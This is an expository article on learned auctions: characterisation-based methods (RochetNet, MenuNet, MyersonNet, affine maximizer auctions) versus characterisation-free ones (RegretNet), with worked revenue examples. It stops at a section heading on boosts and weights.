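# Characterisation-based and characterisation-free learned auctions: what each guarantees and what each can express

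## Truthful auctions and the two ways of learning them

A learned auction is an auction whose rules contain adjustable numbers that a computer has fitted to sampled bidder values, usually by gradient descent, to maximise the seller's revenue. Learned auctions are part of mechanism design, the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for people who hold private information and act in their own interest. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm introduced *automated mechanism design*, in which a computer designs the rules, in the early 2000s. *Differentiable economics* is the more recent name for doing this with neural networks.

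Search engines auction advertising space and governments auction radio spectrum, so small improvements in the rules can be worth a lot. In their March 2025 survey *Automated Mechanism Design*, Curry, Fan and colleagues cite work at Yahoo that tuned a single parameter of its ad auctions and raised revenue by millions of dollars. They knew of no equally important auction designed by a very general automated method.

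Bidders may misstate what the items are worth to them. One group of methods deals with this by searching only among rules under which, by a theorem, bidders can't gain by lying. Another lets a neural network represent almost any rule and, during training, penalises whatever a bidder could gain by lying.

### The model

A seller has $m$ items and faces $n$ bidders. Bidder $i$ values each set $S$ of items at $v_i(S) \ge 0$, and only bidder $i$ knows these values. An *additive* bidder values a set at the sum of its items' values, $v_i(S) = \sum_{j \in S} v_{ij}$, so $m$ numbers describe that bidder. A *unit-demand* bidder needs only one item, like a traveller booking a hotel room, and values a set at the value of its most valuable item, $\max_{j \in S} v_{ij}$. Each bidder's values are drawn from a probability distribution, and in most of this literature they are independent of the other bidders'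 values. The seller knows the distribution or has a sample from it.

Every bidder submits a bid $b_i$, which is a claim about its values and may be false. The auction is a pair of rules $(g, p)$. Given all the bids $b$, the allocation rule $g$ determines what each bidder receives and the payment rule $p$ what each bidder pays. An allocation may be a lottery that gives bidders items with stated probabilities, provided the probabilities for any one item add up to at most 1. A bidder's utility is value minus payment:

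$$u_i(v_i; b) = v_i(g_i(b)) - p_i(b).$$

Write $b_{-i}$ for the bids of everyone except $i$. An auction is *truthful* if

$$u_i(v_i; (v_i, b_{-i})) \;\ge\; u_i(v_i; (b_i, b_{-i})) \quad \text{for all } i,\ v_i,\ b_i,\ b_{-i},$$

that is, if no bidder can gain by misreporting, whatever the others bid. The literature also calls this strategy-proof, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC). An auction is *individually rational* if

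$$u_i(v_i; (v_i, b_{-i})) \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for all } i,\ v_i,\ b_{-i},$$

so that an honest bidder never ends up worse off than by staying at home. The design problem is to maximise the expected sum of payments over all auctions with both properties.

A sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays its own bid is not truthful. A bidder who values a painting at 80 and faces a rival bid of 50 gains nothing by bidding 80 but 29 by bidding 51.

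Designers can still restrict attention to truthful auctions without losing revenue, because of the revelation principle. Suppose some other auction gives every bidder a strategy that is best whatever the others do. The seller can instead ask bidders for their values and play those strategies on their behalf. Sales and payments stay the same, and no bidder has a reason to lie.

A weaker condition, Bayesian incentive compatibility, requires only that honesty be best on average when the other bidders are honest and their values follow the known distribution. Much of the theory of multi-item auctions uses this condition, but researchers mostly try to make learned auctions satisfy the stronger one, which does not depend on what bidders believe about one another.

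### One item

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding their true values, because a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay. *Optimal Auctions Through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the revenue problem with two bidders whose values are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$. The seller collects the lower value, which averages 1/3.

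A reserve price $r$ improves on this. The item now sells only to a bid of at least $r$, and the winner pays $r$ or the other bid, whichever is larger. With probability $2r(1-r)$ exactly one bidder clears the reserve and pays $r$. With probability $(1-r)^2$ both clear it, and the winner pays the lower value, on average $r + (1-r)/3$. Expected revenue is therefore

$$R(r) = 2r^2(1-r) + (1-r)^2\,\frac{1+2r}{3} = \frac13 + r^2 - \frac43 r^3 .$$

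This reaches its maximum of 5/12 at $r = 1/2$. The seller keeps the item a quarter of the time, but the extra revenue when only one bidder exceeds the reserve more than makes up for the lost sales.

Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that no truthful, individually rational auction beats 5/12 here, and he solved the single-item problem in general. His device is the *virtual value*. For a bidder whose value has distribution function $F$ and density $f$, it is

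$$\varphi(v) = v - \frac{1 - F(v)}{f(v)} .$$

The subtracted term is the cost to the seller of leaving bidders with values above $v$ enough profit that they don't bid as if their value were $v$. Expected revenue in a truthful auction equals the expected virtual value of the winner, as long as a bidder with the lowest possible value makes no profit. The seller should therefore give the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, and keep it if all virtual values are negative. When $\varphi$ is not increasing, Myerson first smooths it. For values uniform on $[0,1]$, $\varphi(v) = 2v - 1$, which is positive exactly when $v > 1/2$, so the rule reduces to a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2.

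### Several items

Myerson's argument works because each bidder has a single number to report. A single-item allocation rule can be part of a truthful auction exactly when a higher bid never lowers the bidder's chance of winning, and the payments then follow from the allocation. A bidder for two items can lie in many ways, for instance by overstating one value and understating the other, and the seller has to deter all such lies at once. According to *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions* (2026), the argument breaks down with several items because truthfulness leaves a much more complicated set of auctions to search. The seller also can't treat each item as a separate problem. Okada and Mikami (2026) point out in *Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items* that the choice of who gets one item can change what the seller can charge for another.

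Applying Myerson's theory to each item separately can be suboptimal even with a single additive buyer, because virtual values computed one item at a time do not reveal the benefit of a bundle discount. Suppose the buyer's values for two items are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$. Myerson's theory prescribes a price of 1/2 for each item, which earns 0.5 in total. Selling the items only as a bundle at price $r \le 1$ earns $r(1 - r^2/2)$, which reaches a maximum of about 0.544 at $r \approx 0.816$. The optimal mechanism offers both the individual items and a discounted bundle, and earns about 0.549.

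With other distributions, the optimal mechanism for a single additive buyer can require lotteries, even infinitely many different ones, and the best achievable revenue can fall when the buyer's values rise. *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, 2026) collects these known oddities.

Few exact solutions are known for several bidders. Andrew Yao solved a case with two items and two possible values per item in 2017, and Liu and colleagues have now extended the two-value solution to any number of identically distributed bidders and items. The first closed form for several additive bidders with continuous, independent and identically distributed item values came in November 2026, when Okada and Mikami found the optimal auction for two bidders and two items, with all four values uniform on $[c, c+1]$ and $c \ge 91/15$ (about 6.07). Their main theorem has been checked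 in the proof assistant Lean. Apart from a reserve price on the pair, their auction splits the items only when each bidder values a different item at more than 1/3 above its rival's value for that item. Otherwise the bidder with the higher total value gets both.

Suppose $c = 7$, the first bidder values the two items at 7.9 and 7.2, and the second values them at 7.6 and 7.4. An auction that maximised total value would split the items, because the first bidder values the first item more and the second bidder values the second item more. The revenue-maximising auction gives both items to the first bidder, whose total value for the pair is 15.1, compared with 15.0 for the second bidder.

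With two bidders and two items, the optimum is still unknown when the interval is lowered to $[0,1]$. This case is the standard small test for learned auctions, so much of the evidence about them concerns it.

### Linear programming over a grid

The first computational approach, due to Conitzer and Sandholm, did without a theory of what optimal auctions look like. Allow each value only $k$ levels. The possible value profiles $v$ then form a finite list, and the unknowns are simply the entries of a table: for every profile, the probability $x_{ij}(v)$ that bidder $i$ gets item $j$, and the payment $p_i(v)$. With $f(v)$ for the probability of a profile, the problem for additive bidders is to maximise

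$$\sum_v f(v) \sum_i p_i(v)$$

subject to

$$\sum_j x_{ij}(v)\,v_{ij} - p_i(v) \;\ge\; \sum_j x_{ij}(v_i', v_{-i})\,v_{ij} - p_i(v_i', v_{-i})$$

for every bidder, profile and misreport $v_i'$, together with $\sum_i x_{ij}(v) \le 1$ for each item and non-negative utility for honest bidders. The $v_{ij}$ are known constants, so every line is linear in the unknowns, and standard software finds the exact optimum for the grid. Lotteries are essential to this. If every $x_{ij}$ must be 0 or 1, the general design problem becomes NP-hard.

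The table has $k^{nm}$ profiles, which makes it too long for all but small auctions. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, the fuller technical version of the work cited above, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019) tried this method on 2 additive bidders and 3 items, with uniform values cut into 5 levels. That gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ profiles. Each profile needs six probabilities and two payments, so there are about $10^5$ variables. Each of the two bidders has about 125 possible reports at every profile, which gives about 4 million constraints. A commercial solver took 69 hours. Ten levels instead of five would mean a million profiles and about two billion constraints, and five bidders with ten items at five levels would mean $5^{50}$ profiles, a 35-digit number. Better hardware than that of 2019 can handle slightly larger auctions, but the number of profiles still grows exponentially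 with the number of bidders and items.

A coarse grid also makes the solution worse. Real values fall between the levels, so Dütting and colleagues rounded each bid to the nearest grid point before looking up the outcome. After rounding, a bidder could gain 0.019 on average by lying, and honest bidders sometimes paid more than their items were worth to them, with an average overpayment of 0.027. Revenue was 1.53, compared with 1.291 for the neural network they trained for the same setting, but an individually rational auction could not have collected part of that 1.53. The network took about nine hours to train, and the average gain from lying was below 0.001. The computation for finer grids did not finish within a week.

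For Bayesian incentive compatibility, known methods turn a nearly truthful grid solution into an exactly truthful one. In *GemNet*, Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024) knew of no counterpart for the stronger dominant-strategy condition. That condition also makes optimal auctions harder to compute. Liu and colleagues show that with two items, identically distributed values and any number of bidders, finding the exact optimal revenue under the dominant-strategy condition is #P-hard, at least as hard as counting the solutions of difficult combinatorial problems, once the number of value levels is part of the input. The Bayesian version has a polynomial-time algorithm. Worst-case results of this kind still allow good approximations, which are the goal of learned auctions.

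### Two classes of learned auction

Learning replaces the table with a formula. The designer picks a family of auctions $(g^w, p^w)$ with a parameter vector $w$, draws $L$ value profiles $v^{(1)}, \dots, v^{(L)}$ from the distribution, and adjusts $w$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^w\!\left(v^{(\ell)}\right),$$

the average revenue with its sign reversed. The training data contain no correct answers to imitate, only bidders to sell to. The number of parameters no longer depends on the number of possible profiles, and values can be continuous. The method does use a great many samples, 640,000 profiles in the 2019 experiments. Curry, Fan and colleagues remark that most papers take hundreds of thousands of samples for granted, which real sales data will not always supply.

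Minimising this loss makes sense only if bidders report their true values. An unconstrained optimiser would charge every bidder its full reported value, and bidders would respond by reporting less. Truthfulness is a condition on infinitely many combinations of values and misreports, which no program can list. *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2026) sorts the existing methods by how they handle this problem.

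*Characterisation-based* methods optimise within a set of auctions that a theorem shows to have the desired incentive properties, so every setting of the parameters gives a truthful auction. *Characterisation-free* methods represent the auction with a general neural network and enforce truthfulness only through a penalty on regret, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting. The leading example is RegretNet, the multi-bidder network of Dütting and colleagues. Although RegretNet's architecture does not guarantee truthfulness, it does guarantee that no item is sold twice, and it guarantees individual rationality by setting each payment as a fraction of the bidder's reported value for what it receives.

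Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson (2022), in *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions*, and Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the ideal method in nearly the same terms. It would handle several bidders and several items, be exactly truthful, and be fully expressive, meaning that with enough parameters it could represent the revenue-optimal truthful auction.

When Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson wrote their paper, each method had only two of three desired properties: truthfulness, expressiveness and support for any number of bidders. RegretNet is expressive and handles any number of bidders, but it is only approximately truthful because a little regret remains after training. RochetNet and MenuNet learn a menu of priced bundles and give the bidder its best option. They are truthful and expressive but handle only one bidder. The affine maximizer auction, which picks the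 allocation with the highest weighted and adjusted total value, is truthful for any number of bidders but cannot represent every truthful auction. Wang and colleagues present GemNet as the first method with all three properties, though it requires a computationally demanding repair to the learned prices after training.

Expressiveness here means which auctions a method can represent. Gradient descent on these objectives is not guaranteed to find the best of them, as Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) point out for GemNet in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*.

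Only some characterisation-based methods have to give up expressiveness for exact truthfulness, because the term covers two situations. In the first, the theorem behind the method describes *all* truthful auctions. For a single bidder, one such theorem identifies them with convex utility functions, so a network built on it can express every truthful auction. A complete description exists for several bidders too, since every truthful auction amounts to offering each bidder a menu that does not depend on that bidder's own bid. The unsolved problem there is how to keep the bidders' separate choices from claiming the same item twice. In the second situation, the theorem shows only that the members of some convenient family are truthful, and truthful auctions exist outside the family. Affine maximizers are the main example. Methods of this second kind must give up some expressiveness, but they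 do not always miss the best auction. For values on $[c, c+1]$, the optimal auction that Okada and Mikami found is an affine maximizer.

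## Theorems that describe every truthful auction, built into a network

For a single bidder, a theorem that covers every truthful auction leads to a small neural network whose parameters are simply a price list.

### Menus and convex utilities

In a truthful auction, if the bids of everyone except bidder $i$ are fixed, each bid that $i$ might submit leads to some bundle, possibly a lottery, and some payment. These pairs form a menu, which may depend on the other bids but not on bidder $i$'s own. No bundle on the menu can have two different prices, because a bidder facing the higher price would switch to the bid that leads to the lower one. An honest bidder must also receive its favourite entry, because otherwise it would gain by submitting the bid that leads to that entry.

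Conversely, any auction that gives each bidder the best entry from a menu its own bid can't affect is truthful, because a false bid can only lead to an equally good or worse entry. Wang and colleagues trace this equivalence, called the menu theorem, to Peter Hammond's 1979 work. In a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2, for example, each bidder's menu has two entries: no item and no payment, or the item at the larger of 1/2 and the highest rival bid.

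In 1987 Jean-Charles Rochet gave a geometric version. Let $u(v)$ be the utility of an additive bidder with values $v = (v_1, \dots, v_m)$ who reports them honestly. A function $u$ comes from a truthful auction exactly when it is convex, never decreases as a value rises, and never rises faster than the values themselves. The gradient of $u$, which exists almost everywhere, gives the probabilities with which the bidder receives each item, and the payment follows:

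$$g(v) = \nabla u(v), \qquad p(v) = \nabla u(v) \cdot v - u(v).$$

Individual rationality adds only the requirement that $u(v) \ge 0$. Curry and colleagues note that the theorem also applies to each bidder in an auction with several bidders once the other bids are fixed.

The bidder's utility $u$ is convex because the bidder picks the best option from a menu. An option that gives the items with probabilities $x$ at price $p$ is worth $x \cdot v - p$ to the bidder, which is a linear function of $v$ plus a constant. So $u$ is the maximum of such functions, which is always convex. Where one option is strictly best, the slope of $u$ is that option's $x$.

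In the other direction, a convex function lies above each of its tangents, so for any two value vectors $v$ and $v'$

$$u(v) \;\ge\; u(v') + \nabla u(v') \cdot (v - v') \;=\; \nabla u(v') \cdot v - p(v').$$

The right-hand side of the tangent inequality is the utility a bidder with values $v$ gets by reporting $v'$, so the inequality is the truthfulness condition. The two conditions on how fast $u$ rises keep every slope between 0 and 1, so that each slope is a valid probability.

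For a single bidder, the seller now maximises the average of $\nabla u(v) \cdot v - u(v)$ over functions $u$ of the right shape. The problem no longer involves comparing true and false reports.

### RochetNet

Dütting and colleagues built RochetNet on this theorem. The network stores $K$ options. Option $k$ is a vector $x^{(k)}$ of allocation probabilities, each between 0 and 1, and a price $p^{(k)}$. An extra option 0, fixed during training, gives nothing and costs nothing. When the buyer submits a bid $b$, the network computes $b \cdot x^{(k)} - p^{(k)}$ for every option, picks the option $k(b)$ with the highest result, and gives the buyer that option's allocation at its price. For a unit-demand buyer, the only change is that the probabilities within each option must add up to at most 1.

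The proof of truthfulness takes one line. For a buyer with values $v$, any false bid $b$ merely selects some other option from the same list, and $k(v)$ is the best on the list:

$$v \cdot x^{(k(v))} - p^{(k(v))} \;\ge\; v \cdot x^{(k(b))} - p^{(k(b))}.$$

The auction is individually rational because the list includes the free empty option, so the left-hand side is never negative. Both properties hold for any parameters, including the random ones at the start of training.

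Every truthful, individually rational auction for one buyer is a menu of this kind, though the menu may have to be infinite, so only the network's size limits which auctions it can express. That limit seems mild in practice. *Mode Connectivity in Auction Design* (Hertrich, Tao and Végh, 2023) highlights an experiment by Dütting and colleagues in a setting where the optimal menu is infinite. The network had 10,000 options available, but the buyers in a large test sample chose only 59.

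Training needs one adjustment, because the choice of a best option is abrupt. Suppose a buyer values an item at 0.70 and the menu price is 0.69. A small price rise brings in a little more money, until the price passes 0.70 and the sale is lost. The derivative at 0.69 reflects the small gain but not the nearby loss, so gradient ascent on the exact rule would keep raising prices until nobody bought anything. Dütting and colleagues therefore replace the hard choice during training with a *softmax*, which spreads the buyer over all the options with weights

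$$s_k(v) = \frac{e^{\kappa\,(v \cdot x^{(k)} - p^{(k)})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} e^{\kappa\,(v \cdot x^{(j)} - p^{(j)})}},$$

and they maximise the average of $\sum_k s_k(v)\, p^{(k)}$. They set $\kappa$ to 1,000. With two options, a buyer who prefers one of them by 0.01 then takes it with a probability above 0.9999, but a buyer who prefers it by only 0.001 takes it with a probability of 0.73. Nearly indifferent buyers now drift away gradually as a price rises, and the gradient registers the lost sales.

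An auction that used the softmax would not be exactly truthful, since the softmax sometimes gives buyers an inferior option. After training, the hard maximum replaces the softmax, so the proof above applies again. Hertrich and colleagues bound the revenue difference between the two rules, which shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\kappa$ if the density of buyers' values has a finite upper limit.

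RochetNet's training objective contains only revenue, because bidders can't profit by lying. RegretNet has to search for each bidder's most profitable lie at every sampled value profile, and repeat that search throughout training.

Gradient ascent could still settle on a poor menu, because revenue can have several local maxima. Hertrich and colleagues give an example with a single paid option in which every path between two local maxima passes through menus with lower revenue than either. With enough options, any two menus are connected by a path along which revenue never falls more than $\varepsilon$ below that of the worse one. Their general guarantee needs $(2/\varepsilon)^{4m}$ options when the buyer's total value is at most 1, which is about 26 billion for two items and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

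A second guarantee, much closer to practice, applies if nearly all the sales from each of the two menus come from about $\sqrt{K}$ of its options. For a menu of 10,000 options that is about 100, so 59 is well within the limit. Hertrich and colleagues stress that such paths make the success of gradient methods easier to understand but do not prove that training will find the best menu.

### Two items with uniform values

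The standard single-bidder test is the earlier example of an additive buyer and two items with values uniform on $[0,1]$. Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent found the optimal menu in 2006. It has four entries and no lotteries:

| Option | Price | Who chooses it | Share of buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | everyone else | 0.333 |
| Item 1 | 2/3 | $v_1 \ge 0.667$ and $v_2 < 0.195$ | 0.065 |
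| Item 2 | 2/3 | $v_2 \ge 0.667$ and $v_1 < 0.195$ | 0.065 |
| Both items | $(4-\sqrt2)/3 \approx 0.862$ | both values at least 0.195, total at least 0.862 | 0.536 |

The figure 0.195 is the difference between the price of the pair and the price of one item. A buyer who already wants one item adds the other if it is worth at least that much. The buyer's utility is

$$u(v) = \max\left\{0,\; v_1 - \tfrac23,\; v_2 - \tfrac23,\; v_1 + v_2 - \tfrac{4-\sqrt2}{3}\right\},$$

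four flat pieces joined into a convex surface, with gradients $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. A buyer with values 0.8 and 0.3 would gain 0.133 from buying the first item alone and 0.238 from buying both, so that buyer takes both. Multiplying each price by its share of buyers gives a revenue of $(12 + 2\sqrt2)/27 \approx 0.5492$.

RochetNet learns a menu very close to this one without any information about its form. In a test by Dütting and colleagues on a sample of about a billion buyers, the learned menu earned a revenue of 0.549175 and the optimal menu earned 0.549187. Their basic version of the network, with 1,000 options, trained in about 10 minutes. RegretNet took 11 hours on the same problem and drew blurrier boundaries between the groups of buyers. It earned 0.554 on a smaller test sample where the optimal menu earned 0.550. An exactly truthful auction can't beat the optimum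 on average, but this limit doesn't apply to RegretNet, which retains a little regret.

For more than two uniform items, the benchmark is the Straight-Jacket Auction of Yiannis Giannakopoulos and Elias Koutsoupias, which sells bundles at fixed prices set by a recursive formula. They proved that it is optimal for up to six items and conjectured that it is optimal for any number. RochetNet came within 0.0001 of its revenue for every number of items from two to ten, and learned nearly the same allocations and prices. With ten items, the learned menu earned 3.477722 and the Straight-Jacket Auction 3.477781. Dütting and colleagues count this as strong evidence for the conjecture, though gradient ascent could have missed a better menu. These larger runs used 10,000 options and about 13 hours of training, and for nine and ten items, requiring the menu to treat all items alike also helped.

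### From learned menus to proofs

A trained RochetNet is easy to read, since its parameters are bundles and prices. This has made it useful to theorists, who can train it on a small case, guess the exact formula from the result, and try to prove that the guess is optimal.

Shen, Tang and Zuo (2018), in *Computer-aided mechanism design*, took the same approach with a similar network, MenuNet. One part of the network outputs a menu, and a second part represents the buyer, who chooses from it. The second part needs no training if the buyer maximises utility, but researchers can replace it with another model of behaviour, including one fitted to data on real buyers. MenuNet divides the buyer's values into a grid instead of sampling them. This gives very precise results for two items but needs far more computation for many, because the number of grid cells grows exponentially. For two uniform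 items, its menu earned 0.5491989, about two millionths below the optimum.

Shen and colleagues then limited the menu to at most three entries, including the empty one. The network produced an asymmetric menu, even though the two items are interchangeable. They proved that the best menu within this limit offers item 1 at 2/3 or both items at 5/6, and earns $59/108 \approx 0.5463$. The best symmetric menu within the limit sells only the pair and earns about 0.5443.

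They also solved a case in which the two values are correlated, with $(v_1, v_2)$ uniform on the triangle where $v_1/2 + v_2 \le 1$. The optimal menu includes a lottery that costs 2/3 and gives the buyer item 2 for certain and item 1 with probability 1/2. The buyer can also get both items for about 0.862. In their experiments, ruling out lotteries reduced revenue by 0.14%. Dütting and colleagues likewise used RochetNet to find a menu for another family of triangles, then proved it optimal.

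*Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design* (Hashimoto, Kuwahara and Nonaka, 2025) used the same procedure to obtain a result for any number of items and a buyer who wants only one. Item $j$'s value lies between 0 and 1 and is at most $x$ with probability $x^{\alpha_j}$, independently of the others. A uniform distribution has $\alpha_j = 1$, and a larger $\alpha_j$ makes high values more likely. The paper proved that the seller should charge the same price for every item, even when the items have very different distributions.

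The price itself is easy to derive. With $A = \alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_n$ for $n$ items, the buyer's highest value is at most $p$ with probability $p^A$, so a common price $p$ earns $p(1 - p^A)$. This is largest at

$$p = (A+1)^{-1/A}.$$

For two uniform items, the price is $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.577$ and the revenue is about 0.385. The hard part was showing that no menu with different prices or lotteries earns more.

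Hashimoto and colleagues also explain why different items can share a price. An item with $\alpha_j = 3$ has the same distribution of values as the best of three uniform items. Selling it alongside one uniform item is therefore like selling four uniform items, except that three of them must stay together. If a common price is optimal without this restriction, it remains optimal under the restriction, because the seller can still charge that price. This argument works only when every $\alpha_j$ is a whole number, but the theorem holds for all positive values.

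Their second theorem covers values that are independent and uniform on $[c, c+1]$. A common price is optimal exactly when $c$ is at most a threshold, which is 1 for two items, about 1.31 for three and about 1.57 for four, and grows without limit as items are added. For two items on $[2,3]$, $c$ is 2, which is above the threshold. Gregory Pavlov showed in 2011 that the seller should in this case offer either item for about 2.282 and also a coin toss between the two for about 2.115.

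Hashimoto and colleagues got their conjecture by training RochetNet on three cases with two or three items. In each case, the probability of a sale jumped from 0 to 1 as the buyer's highest value crossed a single threshold. To prove the first theorem, they used a *dual problem*, a minimisation problem in which every admissible solution gives an upper bound on revenue. If a bound equals the revenue of the guessed menu, the menu must be optimal. They solved the dual numerically for two uniform items, recognised simple formulas in the plots, and generalised them. They acknowledge that, in hindsight, someone might have guessed such a simple mechanism without a computer.

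In *Optimal Automated Market Makers*, Curry, Fan and Parkes (2024) extended RochetNet from selling to a dealer who both buys and sells, so allocations may be negative. In one design they proved optimal, a trader can buy one good for 5/6 or sell another for 1/6. Making both trades separately would cost the trader a net 2/3, but making them together costs only about 0.43. Bundled offers like this raised the dealer's profit by up to 11.4% compared with a separate market for each good.

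### One item and several bidders

With one item, the corresponding theorem is Myerson's, under which a higher bid must never lower a bidder's chance of winning. Dütting and colleagues turned this into a network called MyersonNet. It gives each bidder $i$ a strictly increasing function $\bar\varphi_i$, which converts the bid into a score. The highest score wins if it is positive, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won:

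$$\bar\varphi_i^{-1}\!\left(\max\{0,\ \text{highest rival score}\}\right).$$

The winner's own bid doesn't affect this price, so the auction is truthful for any increasing functions. The network learns these functions, and the best choice is Myerson's virtual value whenever that is strictly increasing.

Suppose bidder 1's value is uniform on $[0,1]$ and bidder 2's is uniform on $[0,2]$. Their virtual values are $2v - 1$ and $2v - 2$. If bidder 1 bids 0.9 and bidder 2 bids 1.3, their virtual values are 0.8 and 0.6. Bidder 1 wins despite the lower bid and pays 0.8, the bid at which its virtual value would equal bidder 2's. The optimal auction handicaps the bidder who is likely to have the higher value, so that bidder pays more when it wins.

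To guarantee an increasing function, MyersonNet builds each $\bar\varphi_i$ from straight lines with positive slopes:

$$\bar\varphi_i(b_i) = \min_k \max_j \left( e^{\alpha^i_{kj}}\, b_i + \beta^i_{kj} \right).$$

The exponential keeps the slopes positive, and minima and maxima of increasing functions are increasing. With enough lines, this form can approximate essentially any continuous increasing function on a bounded range. Its inverse, which is used to compute payments, follows directly from the same parameters. As in RochetNet, a softmax replaces the choice of winner during training, and the auction uses the exact second-price rule afterwards.

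Dütting and colleagues tested MyersonNet on four problems with known solutions, using only 1,000 sampled profiles for training. For three bidders with values uniform on $[0,1]$, it matched the optimal revenue of 0.531, while a second-price auction without a reserve earned 0.500. For five bidders with values uniform on $[0,1], [0,2], \dots, [0,5]$, it earned 2.305 out of a possible 2.314, compared with 2.025 for the second-price auction. The largest shortfall, 2.355 against an optimal 2.368, was on a distribution where Myerson's auction requires smoothing the virtual values. The smoothed function has flat stretches, and MyersonNet's strictly increasing functions can only approximate them.

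### Several bidders and several items

MyersonNet can serve several bidders because they all compete in a single ranking, which has only one winner. With several items, each bidder still has its own menu, but neither the menu theorem nor Rochet's theorem determines which menus are compatible. Okada and Mikami say that one difficulty of the multi-bidder problem is that the menus must be jointly feasible for every combination of reports.

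If a seller offered the Manelli–Vincent menu to each of two bidders with uniform values, each bidder would choose honestly. If the items were digital files that the seller could copy, the auction would be two single-bidder problems. But a physical item can go to only one bidder, and the shares in the table above imply that both bidders would choose bundles containing the same item about 44% of the time.

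Dividing a contested item after the bidders have chosen destroys truthfulness. For example, the bidder with values 0.8 and 0.3 chooses both items for 0.862. If the rival chooses item 1 alone and a coin toss decides who gets it, the bundle is worth only 0.7 on average to the first bidder, who would have done better to bid zero. Lowering the price to match doesn't restore truthfulness in general. Wang and colleagues explain that when menus depend on the rivals' bids, a bidder's report affects what a rival is offered, so it also affects what the rival chooses and how much of its own bundle the bidder loses. The bidder is therefore no longer choosing from a fixed menu.

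Serving the bidders in turn preserves truthfulness, since the second bidder chooses only from what the first has left. But the first bidder's prices then ignore the second bidder's bid, so the seller loses much of the benefit of competition. This loss occurs even with one item and two bidders whose values are uniform on $[0,1]$. The best prices are then 5/8 for the first bidder and 1/2 for the second, and the seller earns about 0.391 on average, compared with 5/12, or about 0.417, in the optimal auction.

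Better menus have to depend on the rivals' bids, but the bidders' choices from them must not allocate the same item twice. GemNet penalises such conflicts during training, so that fewer remain to be removed by its final price adjustment.

In the optimal auction that Okada and Mikami found for values on $[c, c+1]$, the bidders' menus fit together exactly. When the rival's total value is above the reserve price, each bidder can buy a single item for the rival's value plus 1/3, or both items for the rival's total value. In the earlier example, the first bidder has values of 7.9 and 7.2 and the second has values of 7.6 and 7.4. The first bidder can buy the pair for 15.0, for a gain of 0.1, while item 1 alone costs 7.93 and would bring a small loss. The second bidder would have to pay 15.1 for the pair, 8.23 for item 1 or 7.53 for item 2, and prefers to buy nothing. The choices never conflict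 because both menus follow from the same decision. Like every affine maximizer, the auction scores each complete allocation and picks the one with the highest score.

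## Affine maximizer auctions and how they are trained

An affine maximizer auction (AMA) starts from a list $\mathcal{A}$ of candidate allocations, each specifying what every bidder gets. Every bidder $i$ has a weight $w_i > 0$, and every candidate $A$ has a boost $\lambda(A)$, which may be negative. The seller fixes the list, weights and boosts before seeing any bids. Kevin Roberts introduced this family of auctions in 1979. It generalises the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which has equal weights, no boosts and every possible allocation on its list.

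### The rule and why it is truthful

Let $b_i(A)$ be the value that bidder $i$'s bid puts on its own part of $A$. Each candidate gets a score,

$$s(A) = \lambda(A) + w_1\, b_1(A) + \dots + w_n\, b_n(A),$$

and the auction picks the candidate with the highest score, called $A^*$.

To find bidder $i$'s payment, the auction deletes that bidder's term from every score and looks for the best score that remains:

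$$W_{-i} = \max_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \left[\, \sum_{j \ne i} w_j\, b_j(A) + \lambda(A) \right].$$

The payment is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{w_i}\left[\, W_{-i} - \sum_{j \neq i} w_j\, b_j(A^*) - \lambda(A^*) \right].$$

The bracket measures how much bidder $i$'s participation lowers the sum of the others' weighted values plus the boost. Dividing by $w_i$ converts that loss back into money. The payment is never negative, because $A^*$ is one of the candidates over which $W_{-i}$ is maximised.

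For the proof, suppose bidder $i$ has true values $v_i$ and its bid leads the auction to some candidate $A$. Its value minus its payment is then

$$u_i = \frac{1}{w_i}\left[\, w_i\, v_i(A) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_j\, b_j(A) + \lambda(A) - W_{-i} \right].$$

Bidder $i$ cannot influence $W_{-i}$. The rest of the bracket is the score of $A$, computed with bidder $i$'s true values. An honest bid makes the auction maximise this score, so no false bid can do better.

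To show individual rationality, let $A'$ be the candidate that attains $W_{-i}$. When bidder $i$ bids honestly, the winning score is at least the score of $A'$, which is $W_{-i} + w_i v_i(A')$. Values are never negative, so the bracket is at least zero.

The proof requires only that the weights are positive and that the parameters don't depend on the bids. The candidates may be lotteries, the list may be short, and the boosts may take any value. A seller can therefore maximise expected revenue over $\mathcal{A}$, $w$ and $\lambda$ as an unconstrained problem, which is how Sun and colleagues formulate it. Poorly chosen parameters reduce the seller's revenue but don't give bidders a reason to misreport their values.

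An AMA also fits the menu theorem. Bidder $i$ faces a menu in which the price of candidate $A$ is

$$\frac{1}{w_i}\left[\, W_{-i} - \sum_{j\ne i} w_j\, b_j(A) - \lambda(A) \right].$$

Every bidder's favourite entry is the same allocation $A^*$, up to ties, so two bidders never choose the same item. If there is only one bidder, with weight 1, and the list includes an empty allocation whose boost of zero is the highest, the AMA becomes a RochetNet menu in which each option's price is the negative of its boost.

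### What boosts and weights do

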